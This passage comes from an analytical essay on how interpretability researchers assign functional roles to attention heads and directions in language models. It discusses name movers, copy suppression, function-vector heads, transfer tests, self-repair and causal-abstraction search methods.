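| Previous-token | 2 | attending to the token just before and copying it forward | the two highest scores on random tokens |
| Duplicate-token | 3 | attending to an earlier copy of the current token | two of them are among the top three on random tokens |
| Induction | 4 | attending to what followed an earlier copy | two of them are among the top five on random tokens |
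| Name mover | 3 | attending to names and copying them | the copying test on OV weights |
| Negative name mover | 2 | attending to names and lowering their scores | the same test with the sign reversed |
| S-inhibition | 4 | making name movers attend less to the repeated name | none |
| Backup name mover | 8 | affecting the answer once the name movers are gone | none specific to the label |

The first five rows, which cover 14 heads, describe operations. The label "backup name mover" describes only what happens after an ablation, and it applies to heads with four different kinds of behaviour.

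The S-inhibition heads fall in between, because their label mentions an effect on other components and not on the answer. As with Lewis's conspirators, that is acceptable if something else ties the description down. Wang and colleagues looked for such a tie by patching in these heads' outputs from altered sentences. Some alterations changed which name was repeated, and others changed where its first mention stood. The logit difference between the two names approximately followed

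```
logit difference  ≈  2.31 × P  +  0.99 × T
```

where P is 1 if the signal about position is correct and −1 if it points to the other name, and T does the same for the identity of the name, with 0 for an unrelated name. With both signals intact, the formula gives 3.30, and the measured value was 3.55. With only the position reversed it gives −1.32 (measured: −0.99), so the model prefers the wrong name. "These heads carry the position of a repeated name and, less strongly, the name itself" is a much better description than "S-inhibition", although Wang and colleagues could not say exactly what form the position signal takes.

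The induction heads in this circuit show that a part's operation does not determine its role. On random tokens, two of them match and copy as the definition of an induction head requires. In the name circuit, their output indicates the position of the first "John", and the S-inhibition heads pass this information on. Wang and colleagues did not work out how the heads produce that signal. Cummins's definition of function allows for such cases, since a part's function depends on which capacity an analysis explains.

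Wang and colleagues used descriptions of operations to predict when the model would fail. If the circuit works by detecting repeated names, a second mention of Mary should disrupt it. They added a short sentence, such as "Mary had a good day", just before the one in which John hands something over. The model preferred "John" 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When they added another mention of John instead, the figure was 0.4%. They admit that somebody could have thought of these sentences without knowing the circuit.

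Labels can lose their original descriptions as other people repeat them. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) describes name movers as the heads responsible for getting the right answer, and S-inhibition heads as responsible for suppressing the wrong one. This does little harm as a passing summary, but the paper studies the roughly one in five prompts on which GPT-2 Small fails, where it matters whether "name mover" refers to copying or to getting the right answer.

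### From "negative name mover" to copy suppression

Later work describes head 10.7, one of the two negative name movers, much more generally. On the name task, the head attends to "Mary" and lowers that name's score, which seems counterproductive. Wang and colleagues speculated that this helps the model avoid placing too much confidence in one answer.

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied the head across the model's training distribution. They propose that its main operation has three steps:

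1. Earlier layers predict a token that has already occurred in the text.
2. The head attends to that earlier occurrence.
3. The head lowers the token's logit.

For example, after "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again. The head attends to the first "love" and lowers its score, which makes "war" more likely. On the name task, the name movers predict "Mary", which has already occurred, so the head lowers its score too. The description mentions neither names nor indirect objects.

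The head's weights support this description. For 84.7% of the tokens in the vocabulary, when the head attends to a token, that token is among the ten whose scores fall most. McDougall and colleagues tested the attention step by giving the QK weights an idealised input that predicts a single token. The predicted token attracted the most attention in 95.7% of cases. The pattern was much weaker when the input represented the token without predicting it, which suggests that the head was not merely matching similar tokens. Matching was a possible explanation because GPT-2 Small uses the same numbers to represent tokens at the input and to score them at the output.

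They then deleted everything the head does apart from copy suppression. They kept its attention only to the 5% of earlier tokens that the model most strongly predicted at that point, and kept only its downward push on those tokens. For comparison, they ablated the head's direct effect on the output completely. The share of the effect that copy suppression covers is then

```
share covered  =  1 −  (shift with only copy suppression left)
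                       ---------------------------------------
                            (shift with the head ablated)
```

Each shift is the average distance between the altered model's probabilities and the original ones, measured by KL divergence. The result was 76.9%, so the shift with the stripped-down head was 23.1% as large as the shift with the head ablated.

The 76.9% figure depends on the measure. Copy suppression covers 82% of the head's net effect on the loss, but only 45% if increases and decreases cannot cancel out. A stricter test, which computed the head's attention from the predictions alone, recovered 25%, or 61% once McDougall and colleagues allowed for related words and fitted two extra numbers for each token in the vocabulary. The original procedure also preserved more than half of the effect of many other late heads, though head 10.7 scored highest, so zero is the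 wrong baseline for judging the 76.9%. There is good evidence that copy suppression is the head's main operation, but its exact share is much less certain.

The new description also connects findings that had seemed separate. Olsson and colleagues had already reported heads that work against repetition on random tokens. McDougall and colleagues found that heads that did this strongly also tended to suppress names strongly, and head 10.7 in GPT-2 Small ranked first in both. The description also implies that the head should stop suppressing "Mary" if the name movers stop predicting that name. This does happen, and it is one source of the self-repair that complicates ablation experiments.

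Somebody who had started from the head's effect on calibration might have given it a third name, "calibration head", because removing its direct effect is enough to turn GPT-2 Small from slightly overconfident to slightly underconfident. McDougall and colleagues suggest that such heads may form because they improve calibration or because they suppress naive copying. They add that the way a head now reduces the loss may differ from the reason it formed.

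### Heads chosen for an operation, heads chosen for an effect

A capable model continues the prompt "hot → cold, big → small, clean →" with "dirty". This is *few-shot learning*, in which the model picks up a task from a few examples in the prompt. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) traced it to a small set of heads. To find them, researchers spoil the examples, for instance by shuffling the answers, and then replace one head's output with its average output on intact prompts for the same task. The head's score is how much this raises the probability of the right answer. The heads with the highest scores are the *function-vector heads*. The sum of their average outputs is a *function vector*, which can make the model perform the task without useful examples.

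Induction heads are defined by an operation they perform on random tokens, and function-vector heads by their effect on few-shot answers. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared the two in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. In seven of the models, no head ranked in the top 2% for both induction score and function-vector score. The scores were still related, since function-vector heads typically had higher induction scores than at least 90% of heads.

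They then ablated induction heads and function-vector heads separately, each time sparing the top heads of the other kind. Ablating function-vector heads greatly reduced few-shot accuracy. In models with over a billion parameters, ablating induction heads reduced it no more than ablating random heads. But on Olsson and colleagues' measure, the difference between loss early and late in the context, ablating induction heads had the larger effect in all but the smallest models, although the gap narrowed with size. The 2022 claim is therefore better supported for the capacity Olsson and colleagues measured than for few-shot learning, which many readers took it to be about.

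*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that induction heads were essential to another capacity, predicting artificial token sequences. Ablating all of them reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance, while ablating the same number of random heads had little effect. A 3-billion-parameter model became much worse but still performed better than chance.

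The claim that function-vector heads drive few-shot learning is informative, even though researchers chose the heads for that effect. Yin and Steinhardt chose them on 26 tasks and tested them on 19 others, so the result could have failed. It shows that different tasks share machinery in a small fraction of the heads. The comparison with induction heads is a little unfair, however, because those heads were ranked by something other than their effect on few-shot tasks. If tasks share machinery, heads ranked by their effect on some few-shot tasks have an advantage on other few-shot tasks.

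As an explanation, the claim does badly on the substitution test. If we replace "function-vector heads" with "heads whose output helps the model answer few-shot prompts" and then remove the part about few-shot prompts, only "heads" remains. The result about induction heads, although negative, is more informative, because researchers had described those heads without mentioning the task of answering few-shot prompts, and their importance to it was an open question.

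Some known facts about function-vector heads could not have been inferred from the score used to select them. On few-shot prompts, these heads attend mostly to the answers in the examples, and some of them show no induction pattern on random tokens. Yin and Steinhardt found that many had been induction heads earlier in training, and that no function-vector heads became induction heads. They speculate that function-vector heads perform a more abstract computation.

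In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) tested whether the heads encode the task itself, such as "give the opposite". They used seven relations, such as opposites and synonyms, each in three formats: English examples, examples in another language, and multiple choice. They scored each head by its causal effect and, separately, by comparing its outputs on every pair of prompts. The second score was high if the outputs were alike whenever two prompts shared a relation, whatever the format. They call the heads that scored highest on this second measure concept-vector heads. In all four models, the top five heads on the two scores did not overlap, and the top 20 shared at most four.

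They also added each kind of vector to a Llama model with 70 billion parameters as it processed ambiguous prompts, which mixed opposites with translations into French. For the word "salty", these were the tokens whose probability rose most:

| Examples used to make the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| English | "sweet", up 56 points | "sweet", up 49 points |
| French | "su", the start of a French word, up 31 points | "sweet", up 54 points |
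| Multiple choice | an opening bracket, up 53 points | "sweet", up 35 points |

The function vector evidently carries the format of the examples as well as the relation, so describing these heads as encoding "the concept of an opposite" would have been wrong, although the heads did affect the answers.

The concept-vector heads have the reverse problem. They fit an independent description well, but patching does not identify them as the heads driving the answers, even when the patched activations come from a different format. Their vectors also usually change the output less. Showing that a component fits an independent description well therefore does not show that the model relies on it for the capacity in question.

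Choosing heads by their effect is still a reasonable way to start, as long as one then describes what they do. *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, isolates heads by causal effect and then examines where they attend and what they write.

### Measuring a role without the task

Two papers from 2026 try to replace hand-made descriptions with a general measure. In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) measure how strongly a head attends, on average, from each kind of token to each other kind across a large body of text, and use this to predict the head's output. The *mean-field deviation* is the difference between the actual and predicted output. It is small for a head that always treats "October" and "was" in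 the same way, and large for an induction head, because what an induction head attends to depends on what came earlier.

Ranking heads by this measure on ordinary text put known in-context heads near the top. Choosing function-vector heads by the size of their deviation on a task's prompts worked about as well as choosing them by causal effect. So heads that researchers had identified only by an effect share a property that can be measured without checking any answers. Heads that track position also rank high, though, so researchers can use a large deviation to choose which heads to examine but not to determine what those heads do.

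Zheng, He and colleagues (2026), in *S³martCirc*, go further and assign roles automatically. They object that labels such as "name mover" apply to one task and depend on human judgement. In their scheme, a *passthrough* component moves information along with little change, and a *functional* one transforms it. To decide which is which, they compute how similar the tokens' vectors are to one another before and after the component:

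```
change  =  ‖ similarities before − similarities after ‖  /  ‖ similarities before ‖
```

The bars denote the size of a table of numbers, calculated as the square root of the sum of their squares. If a text has two tokens whose similarity is 0.8 before and 0.2 after, the change is 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75. The training objective favours "passthrough" when the change is below 1 and "functional" when it is above 1.

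The formula mentions no task, but it does not quite measure what the names suggest. For example, a perfect previous-token head copies each vector one place forward unaltered, except that the first token has nothing before it and keeps its own. Given the string A B A, where the vectors for A and B have similarity 0, the head outputs A, A and B. The only matching pair was the first and third tokens, and it is now the first and second. The change is √2, about 1.41, so a head that only moves information counts as functional. Vectors in real models usually resemble one another more than this, which lowers the score, and the method did classify a real previous-token head as passthrough. The measure is cruder still for a single neuron, because the calculation first scales every output to length 1, which reduces a single number to its sign.

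Zheng and colleagues tested the method on a circuit from earlier work that predicts the last letter of an acronym. The method recovered four of the circuit's eight heads. According to the earlier work, two of those four can each play either of two roles depending on the intervention, but the method labelled one passthrough and the other functional. Zheng and colleagues say each head got only one label because the method reports only its dominant contribution.

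The method also makes a component's role depend on the task. It searches for important components and assigns their roles together, on the grounds that a component's "function is defined by its contribution to the task". It measures importance by how well the model performs the task, and it computes the similarities on the task's own prompts. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the same component may therefore receive different labels in different tasks. Computing the change on random repeated tokens, or on a broad sample of ordinary text, would give each component one score that did not depend on the task.

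## Testing whether the part contributes to the capacity

A component can fit an independent description and still contribute little to the capacity, as the concept-vector heads did. So a claim about its role also needs evidence that the network uses what the component does. Researchers look for this evidence by removing the component, decoding information from it, restoring its activation after an ablation, or moving its activation into a different prompt. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, ran all four experiments on attention heads and found that success in the first three did not predict success in the fourth.

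| Experiment | What success supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Ablate the component, and the behaviour gets worse. | The behaviour depends on the component. | What the component carries and why the model needs it |
| Decode the task from its activation with a probe. | The information is present there. | Whether any later part uses it |
| Ablate it, then restore its own activation at some positions in the same prompt, and the behaviour recovers. | The model needs the component's output at those positions. | Whether that output is specific to the task |
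| Move its activation into a prompt that asks for something else, and the answer changes to match. | The activation carries the request in a form that works in a new context. | How the model carries out the request |

The units a₁ and a₂ in the small network passed the most demanding of these tests when we patched them. Information is much less cleanly separated in a language model, where the activation of one head can depend on the task, the wording and the likely answer all at once.

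### A head that passes three tests and fails the fourth

Quirke studied Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Five families of prompts tested simple computation: arithmetic, comparing numbers, properties of numbers (such as being odd or even), dates, and clock times. A sixth, factual questions such as what a country's capital is, served as a control. Each family had 25 prompts.

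Quirke looked for promising heads by setting one head's output to zero at every position and measuring the fall in the log-probability of the right answer. A head scored well if this fall was much larger for one family than for any other. The five best heads for each family formed a set. In 13 of the 18 combinations of model and family, removing the set harmed performance on the intended family far more than on the others.

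Qwen's set for clock times was one of the clearest. Removing its five heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875 nats, which divides its probability by about 6.5. The largest drop in any other family was 0.486 nats, a factor of about 1.6. The leading head was 0.0, the first head in the first layer. After ablating it, Quirke restored its normal output at prompt positions only, which repaired 82% of the damage. Restoring it at answer positions repaired only 6%, so the head matters mainly while the model processes the question. A probe could also distinguish the families using the selected heads' activations.

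The transfer test checks whether head 0.0 carries the instruction to add or subtract. Suppose one prompt is about the time two hours *after* 5:00 and another is about the time two hours *before* 5:00. If the head carries "add", copying its activation from the first prompt into the second should push the model towards 7:00.

When Quirke moved the head's activation from addition prompts into subtraction prompts, the log-probability of the source prompt's answer rose by 1.209 nats. It rose by 1.338 nats in a control where both prompts asked for the same computation. Since the control had no change of operation to transfer, a rise of this size is not evidence that an operation was transferred. Answers in the wrong format also gained probability. The head was evidently carrying broad information about the source prompt.

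The other heads that worked mainly at prompt positions did no better:

| Model and family | Head | Damage repaired from prompt positions | Change in score of source answer (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, clock times | 0.0 | 0.82 | +1.209 (control: +1.338) |
| Llama, number properties | 0.5 | 1.00 | +0.001 |
| Llama, comparison | 8.11 | 0.95 | −0.210 |
| Llama, comparison | 6.4 | 1.04 | −0.015 |
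| Mistral, dates | 25.12 | 1.02 | +0.001 |
| Mistral, comparison | 8.1 | 0.95 | +0.126 |

The last row does not show even the weak success it seems to. The transfer narrowed the gap between the scores of the source answer and the correct answer by 0.236, but a control with the same relation in both prompts narrowed it by 0.279.

Decoding was especially weak evidence that a head contributes to the capacity, because information about the task seems to be available in many places. Probes identified the family from a set's activations with an accuracy of 0.76 to 0.93, but the activations of heads that Quirke picked at random from the same layers separated the families at least as well.

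Even the ablation results could lead to the wrong label. Head 23.12 in Qwen stood out in the search for arithmetic heads, and restoring it at answer positions repaired all the damage. But on a larger set of prompts, removing it made 9.2% of the arithmetic answers wrong and up to 10% of the answers in another family, mostly clock times. The head supports the answer in some way, but "arithmetic head" would be a poor name for it.

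### What a failed transfer leaves open

Quirke ran the transfer test with all its controls in roughly 8 of the 15 combinations of three models and five computation families, and found no clean transfer. This could mean that the heads don't carry the computation, or that the method can't detect it when they do. To find out, Quirke tried the method on states already known to carry a task.

Injecting a function vector into Qwen on prompts that didn't specify the task raised the success rate on a comparison task from 0.267 to 0.800. But the same vector never succeeded when the prompt explicitly specified the opposite. The tests on heads resemble this harder case, since the prompt receiving the activation already specifies a different task.

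The other positive control used a tiny transformer that Quirke trained three times, from different random starting points, to add and subtract, keeping only the last digit of the result. All three copies learned the task perfectly, but only one developed a compact internal state that specified the operation. In that copy, the intervention raised the rate of switching between operations from 0.04 to 0.94, compared with 0.33 for the best random intervention of the same size. The method can therefore override an instruction in at least one network, but this result doesn't establish that it would work on attention heads in a large model.

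An extension to longer sums had a similar result. In problems of the form (a ± b) × c, a probe could easily read from Qwen's activations whether the inner operation was addition or subtraction. Adding the corresponding direction during generation never produced the other operation's answer, in 32 trials of switching addition to subtraction and 32 of the reverse. With 32 trials, a 95% confidence interval still allows a true rate of up to 10.9%, but that is below the 30% Quirke had specified in advance as the effect worth detecting. The result was the same for (a ± b) + c. For one of the two switches on the multiplication problems, however, the intervention barely affected the model, so that failure is weaker evidence. An attempt to repeat the experiment in Llama broke down before the injection and supports no conclusion.

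Quirke therefore doesn't claim that these models lack a movable state for choosing an operation. Such a state could be in the ordinary neurons, in a direction in the residual stream, or spread across several heads. If ten heads all signal "subtract", changing one of them to "add" may do nothing. The transfer results for individual heads also lack confidence intervals, and the prompts used fixed templates.

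Cummins's definition of function doesn't require a head's output to work in another prompt. A head that helps the model keep track of a question as it reads could therefore have a role and still fail every transfer test. The result for head 0.0 is evidence against the claim that it carries the instruction to add, but not against the claim that Qwen needs it while reading questions about clock times.

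### When removing a part changes very little

Ablation can also make a working part look useless, as with Cummins's left kidney or the spare copy of a₁ and a₂. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) describes the same problem with redundant attention heads.

The backup name movers in GPT-2 Small are the best-known example. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how far they make up for the loss of the name movers. Removing all three name movers lowered the logit difference between the two names only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the eight backup heads roughly tripled their direct contribution, from 0.57 to 1.68. Freezing the backups at their original outputs, so that they couldn't respond, lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57.

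Someone who saw only the drop of 0.28 might decide that the name movers hardly matter. Someone who ablated a single backup in the intact model might decide the same about the backup. The problem is easiest to see in a made-up network with three parts:

```
output = p + b + n

p = 1                    the main part
b = max(0, 1 − p)        a backup
n = 0                    a part with nothing to do here
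```

The output is 1. Removing any one part leaves it at 1, because b rises to 1 when p is gone. In the intact network, the usual measurements can't distinguish b from n. Both have an activation of zero, removing either changes nothing, and raising either by a small amount would raise the output equally. A difference appears only after p is removed, when removing b as well takes the output to 0 and removing n still does nothing. Gong and colleagues prove that this can happen in general, so no score based only on such measurements of individual parts in the intact model is guaranteed to find backups.

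Their remedy is to measure each head's ablation effect before and after removing the main heads, and rank heads by the increase. On the name task, this method gives a documented backup a 0.941 chance of ranking above a randomly chosen other head, compared with 0.665 for the best method that uses only the intact model. Removing three other heads with a similar effect on the output did not reveal the backups, so the method depends on which heads are removed, not just on damage to the model.

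That score slightly overstates how well the method works. Researchers originally identified the backups by what changed after removing the name movers, so the score partly measures agreement between two versions of the same method. The freezing experiment is better evidence. Freezing the eight heads that the method ranked highest reduced the model's performance by 0.90, against 0.27 for random heads, although the figure for random heads varied a lot. Evidence from outside the name task is weaker. The ranking agreed with a separate measure of repair in 11 of 12 cases, but the average correlation was only 0.123. In eight other models, adding the heads the method selected to an incomplete circuit always worked better than adding random heads, but it worked better than adding the model's next-best induction heads in only five.

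### How much of a head's effect disappears

To measure compensation, researchers compare two effects of a component. Its *direct effect* is what its output adds to the score of a token, with every other component held fixed. Its *total effect* is the change in that score when they ablate the component and let the later components respond. If a head adds 0.5 to the right answer's score but ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, later components have made up the other 0.3, which is called *self-repair*.

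McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, removed whole attention layers from a 7-billion-parameter model in the Chinchilla family as it completed 1,209 factual statements. Often one later attention layer increased its contribution. Some later layers of ordinary neurons had been lowering the favoured answer's score, and they now lowered it less. In the middle layers, where the effects were strongest, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost score. The model had been trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches parts off during training, so dropout can't be the whole explanation for such backups, although it was an early guess.

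Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found self-repair in several model families when they removed single heads on ordinary text. The repair was usually incomplete and varied widely from token to token. Sometimes the later parts overcorrected, so that removing a helpful head improved the prediction.

Some of this repair doesn't involve another component taking over at all. Before computing the final scores, a transformer divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its size. Removing a head often makes the stream smaller, so the division leaves everything else larger. Suppose the right token has a score of 15, the head adds 0.5 of it, and the divisor shrinks enough to magnify everything by 2%:

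```
change in score  =  0.02 × 15  −  1.02 × 0.5  =  0.30 − 0.51  =  −0.21
```

More than half of the head's effect seems to vanish, even though no other head or neuron has responded. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that this rescaling makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average.

They also ask what the "true effect" of a perfectly repaired head would be, and whether the head is irrelevant or important but compensated for. Stating the capacity helps here. The name movers have a role in how the intact model chooses a name, because they do much of the choosing, while the backups have a role in how the model still chooses the right name after losing three heads. A single ablation score can't measure contributions to both capacities.

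### Spare parts or counterweights

The label "backup name mover" suggests a part that acts only when another fails. Rushing and Nanda found that some of these heads copy names on ordinary text with nothing removed. The heads also began copying names when the researchers fed them the residual stream that the regular name movers normally read. We can therefore describe these heads independently of their backup role, as parts that copy names under certain conditions that the name task doesn't usually create.

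Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, go further and argue that self-repair isn't a reaction to damage. They asked four models whether statements were true or false, using pairs of statements that differed in a single fact. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for over half of the verdict. The researchers weakened the signal in these neurons by degrees, then reversed it, and measured what later components contributed to the verdict. Most fitted a straight line:

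```
contribution  =  own  +  γ × λ
```

Here λ is the strength of the signal. It is 1 in the intact model, 0 when the signal is removed and −1 when it is fully reversed. The constants *own* and γ belong to the later component. If *own* is 1 and γ is −2, the component contributes −1 in the intact model, 1 with the signal removed and 3 with it reversed. The component follows the same rule in all three cases, although an ablation would make it look as if it had started compensating for the missing signal. Ahmad and colleagues call components with a negative γ *counterweights*.

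They used the weights alone to choose which components to test, picking ones that promote or suppress words such as "true" and "false". Of the 81 that the signal could reach, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at three strengths also predicted the contributions at two intermediate strengths fairly well, which would not happen with a part that switched on only after some threshold.

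Their equation also shows why different ablations of the same component can disagree. Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 for a true statement and 1 for its false partner, so the neutral value, halfway between them, is 2. For the true statement, setting the neuron to zero moves the activation past both the neutral value and the false partner's value (λ = −2). For the false statement, it moves the activation further from neutral (λ = 2). Zeroing the neuron would therefore push the model towards "false" in both cases rather than remove the information.

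Wang and colleagues avoided setting a head's output to zero for a related reason, which is that later parts of the network may depend on its average output. They replaced each output with its average over similar sentences containing three unrelated names. This keeps whatever is constant across those sentences, such as their grammar, and removes information about which name is repeated.

On the name task, seven of the ten heads that Ahmad and colleagues could reach fitted the straight line, and all seven were counterweights. The account works well for those seven, but the other three did not fit. The main experiments also cover only true-or-false verdicts at one position in the text, and the line flattens once the reversal goes beyond λ = −1. It is therefore too early to say that all self-repair works this way. Still, we don't need to suppose that a model keeps spare parts *in order to* survive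 ablation, which it would never encounter in normal use.

### Testing from both ends

Philosophers of neuroscience have faced the same problem of showing that a part belongs to a mechanism. Carl Craver's answer, from 2007, was *mutual manipulability*. As Craver, Glennan and Povich, in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, restate it, three conditions together are enough to show that what a part does is relevant to what the whole does:

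1. The part belongs to the whole.
2. Some change to what the part does changes what the whole does.
3. Some change to what the whole does changes what the part does.

A roundworm backs away when something touches its head. A researcher could silence a touch neuron and see whether the worm still backs away, then touch an intact worm and see whether the neuron fires. Similarly, a researcher could ablate an attention head in a language model and see whether the model's answer changes, then give the intact model the task and measure the head's activity.

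The third condition rules out parts that matter to almost everything a system does without being part of how it does any particular thing. If a head gives the same output for every prompt, zeroing it might ruin the model's answers, which would meet the second condition. But it would fail the third, because giving the model a name task wouldn't change what the head does.

Critics object that the third condition requires an impossible experiment. Craver borrowed the idea of an *ideal intervention* from James Woodward's theory of causation. To test whether A causes B, we change A in a way that can affect B only through A. But *A Note on Constitutive Relevance in Mechanisms* explains that here one of the two is part of the other, so nobody can manipulate them independently. The neuron's firing is part of the worm's backing away, much as a note is part of a melody, and changing a melody already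 means changing some of its notes.

Craver and colleagues accept that wholes and their parts don't cause each other, but reply that the experiments never required them to. Touching the worm is an intervention on the *input* to the process, and the worm's movement is the *output*. The neuron's firing is an effect of the touch and a cause of the movement. Craver and colleagues call this relation "causal betweenness", and they revise the test to use matched experiments, one starting from the input and one from the part.

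When we patched a₁ to 1 in the small network on the input (1, 1, 0, 1), the output fell from 0.01 to 0. Changing x₂ from 1 to 0 instead also raises a₁ to 1 and lowers the output to 0. Setting a₁ alone to the value that the input change gives it therefore has the same effect on the output as the input change itself. Activation patching allows the same comparison in language models.

The philosophical argument continues. In *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, Baumgartner and Casini deny that the new theory preserves the spirit of the old one without its confusion. In *Constitutive Relevance in Interlevel Experiments*, Şerban and Holm describe the critics' proposal to treat the part-whole relation as the best explanation of why nobody can separate changes in the whole from changes in its parts.

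The reply seems good enough to work with for neural networks, because the prompt, the head's activation and the final scores are distinct events, and researchers can control each of them. But betweenness is very common in a transformer, where nearly every component lies on some path from the prompt to the answer. Matched experiments can show that a head's response to a change of name affects the answer, but describing what the head does is a separate task. The test can also miss a backup component, since changing it in the intact model may not affect the answer. Craver and colleagues offer their test only as a sufficient condition, so failing it doesn't show that a part is irrelevant.

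### How neuroscientists choose between functions

Mace (2025), in *Function Ascription Practices in Circuit Interventions*, examines how neuroscientists assign functions to parts of brain circuits. Her main example is the dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus. In one well-known series of experiments, researchers marked the dentate gyrus cells that were active while mice explored a box. They later reactivated those cells while giving the mice shocks in a different box. When the mice were returned to the first box, where they had never been shocked, they froze in fear. The researchers concluded that the cells stored a memory of the first box.

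The result fits that conclusion, but by Mace's count it also fits at least six possible functions. The cells might store only part of the memory, for example, or act as an index to a memory stored in the cortex. According to Mace, the researchers settled on storage largely because earlier work had claimed to find stored memories in the same place. She notes the worry that this is circular, but sets it aside because such circularity is "pervasive and often benign".

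Using a borrowed description of a part to interpret new results is circular. This is harmless only if the results could overturn the description, and the same condition applies to revising a capacity in light of its parts. If a paper borrows the label "name mover" for an attention head and then interprets every effect of removing the head as a failure to move names, its results add no support for the label.

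Mace prefers what she calls *subtractive analysis*, in which researchers choose a few candidate functions and design experiments to distinguish them. They can rule out candidates one by one, vary the task while studying the same part, or compare different parts across tasks. One group switched off the dentate gyrus at different stages of a fear experiment. Switching it off during training impaired learning, but switching it off later did not stop the mice from remembering their fear in the box where they had learned it. That seemed to rule out a role in retrieval. The group then let some mice explore a similar, harmless box beforehand. With the dentate gyrus off, these mice froze less in the dangerous box, apparently because they confused it with the harmless one. The dentate gyrus seems to help with a more specific kind of retrieval, telling similar places apart.

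Quirke's controls follow the same logic. Moving an activation between prompts with different computations tests whether the head carries the computation. Moving it between prompts with the same computation, or with different computations but the same answer, tests whether something else explains the result.

Mace identifies two obstacles for neuroscientists, and only the second also affects neural network researchers. The first is that experimenters can't hold the rest of a brain circuit fixed while they change one part, so they have to infer that part's contribution from behaviour that many other parts also shape. Network researchers can freeze every other component and measure the direct effect exactly. The second is that researchers have to think of a candidate function before they can test for it. Mace suspects that many failures to tell functions apart come from tasks that are too simple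 and too standardised, and recommends varying them.

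## Search methods that can produce the role they report

Researchers with a candidate role in mind can use a computer to search for a component that plays it. They often need to, because the component may be a direction, and a layer has far too many directions to try by hand. But the usual method adjusts the direction until copying it has the effect the role requires, so seeing that effect afterwards is weaker evidence that the direction plays the role than it would be if the direction had been chosen in some other way.

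### Matching a network to an algorithm

A search needs a standard for when a network implements an algorithm, and the theory of *causal abstraction* provides one. A network implements an algorithm if changing a variable in the algorithm always gives the same answer as making the matching change in the network.

The small pair-comparison network meets this standard for inputs of zeros and ones. The test matches the variable "the first pair differs" with the units a₁ and a₂. Each swap uses two inputs, called the base and the source. The algorithm runs on the base with the variable set to its source value, and the network runs on the base with a₁ and a₂ patched in from the source run. Sixteen inputs give 256 such swaps, and the network and the algorithm produce the same output on all of them. The share of swaps with the same output is the *interchange intervention accuracy*, here 100%.

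If we match the same variable with b₃ instead, they agree on only 160 of the 256 swaps (62.5%). Although b₃ also indicates whether the first pair differs, b₁ and b₂ depend on that pair too, and copying b₃ doesn't change them.

An *alignment map* is the function that matches a network's internal states to the algorithm's variables. In the hand-built network, the map only has to pick out two units. In Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, a two-neuron example shows why that is often not enough. The network decides whether two inputs are both 1:

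```
h₁ = 0.94·x₁ − 0.34·x₂
h₂ = 0.34·x₁ + 0.94·x₂
output = h₁ + h₂ − 1.8        (above zero means "both are 1")
```

The network is right on all four inputs. Suppose we match h₁ with the first input and copy it from (1, 1) into (0, 1). The algorithm now has two 1s and outputs yes, but the network computes 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, which means no. This is the only failure in sixteen swaps, but it shows that h₁ isn't quite the first input, because the weights have rotated the inputs by 20 degrees. If we rotate the activations back, copy the first coordinate, and rotate forward again, the output for this swap is 0.08 and all sixteen swaps succeed.

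In a large network nobody knows the rotation in advance. *Distributed alignment search*, or DAS, finds one by gradient descent:

1. The researcher writes down an algorithm, chooses one of its variables and a layer of the network, and decides how many coordinates the variable may occupy.
2. For many pairs of inputs, the algorithm supplies the answer it would give if that variable had its source value.
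3. A program rotates the layer's activations for both inputs, copies the chosen coordinates from source to base, rotates back, and runs the rest of the network.
4. The program compares the network's answer with the algorithm's and adjusts the rotation to make the algorithm's answer more likely. The network's weights stay fixed.
5. After many repetitions, the researcher measures how often the two agree.

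On a trained pair-comparison network with sixteen neurons per layer, the best rotation reached 100% in the first hidden layer, while a search through groups of whole neurons reached only 60%.

Evidential circularity can enter at step 4, because the search picks the direction on the basis that copying it changes the answer. In ordinary patching, a researcher picks a head before finding out whether copying it changes the answer. The search can still fail. When the algorithm's variable was the identity of the first object, accuracy stayed near 50%, which is chance. Testing on new inputs can also reveal a rotation that merely fits the training pairs, as it does with double dipping. But it can't show whether the network itself uses the direction that way, because a rotation that exploits an accident of the network's geometry may work equally well on new inputs.

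A perfect score doesn't settle what a component represents. In another experiment, a language model judged whether one sentence follows from another when a single word changes, as when "taxi" becomes "car". The search found a component that behaved exactly like the variable "the first word entails the second". But a further search inside that component found a representation of one of the two words, with up to 98% accuracy, so the component stored the two words rather than whether one entails the other. The same check on the pair-comparison network scored only 51%, so that network seems to represent the relation itself.

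### What an unrestricted map can do

A rotation is a very limited kind of map. Networks may encode some variables in ways that no rotation can isolate, so it is tempting to allow more flexible maps. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved what follows if we allow any reversible map at all. They assume that

- the possible inputs can be listed, as all finite strings of text can;
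- no two inputs produce the same activations in any layer;
- in every layer, each possible answer has some activations that would produce it;
- the network has enough components, in the right order, to match all the algorithm's variables;
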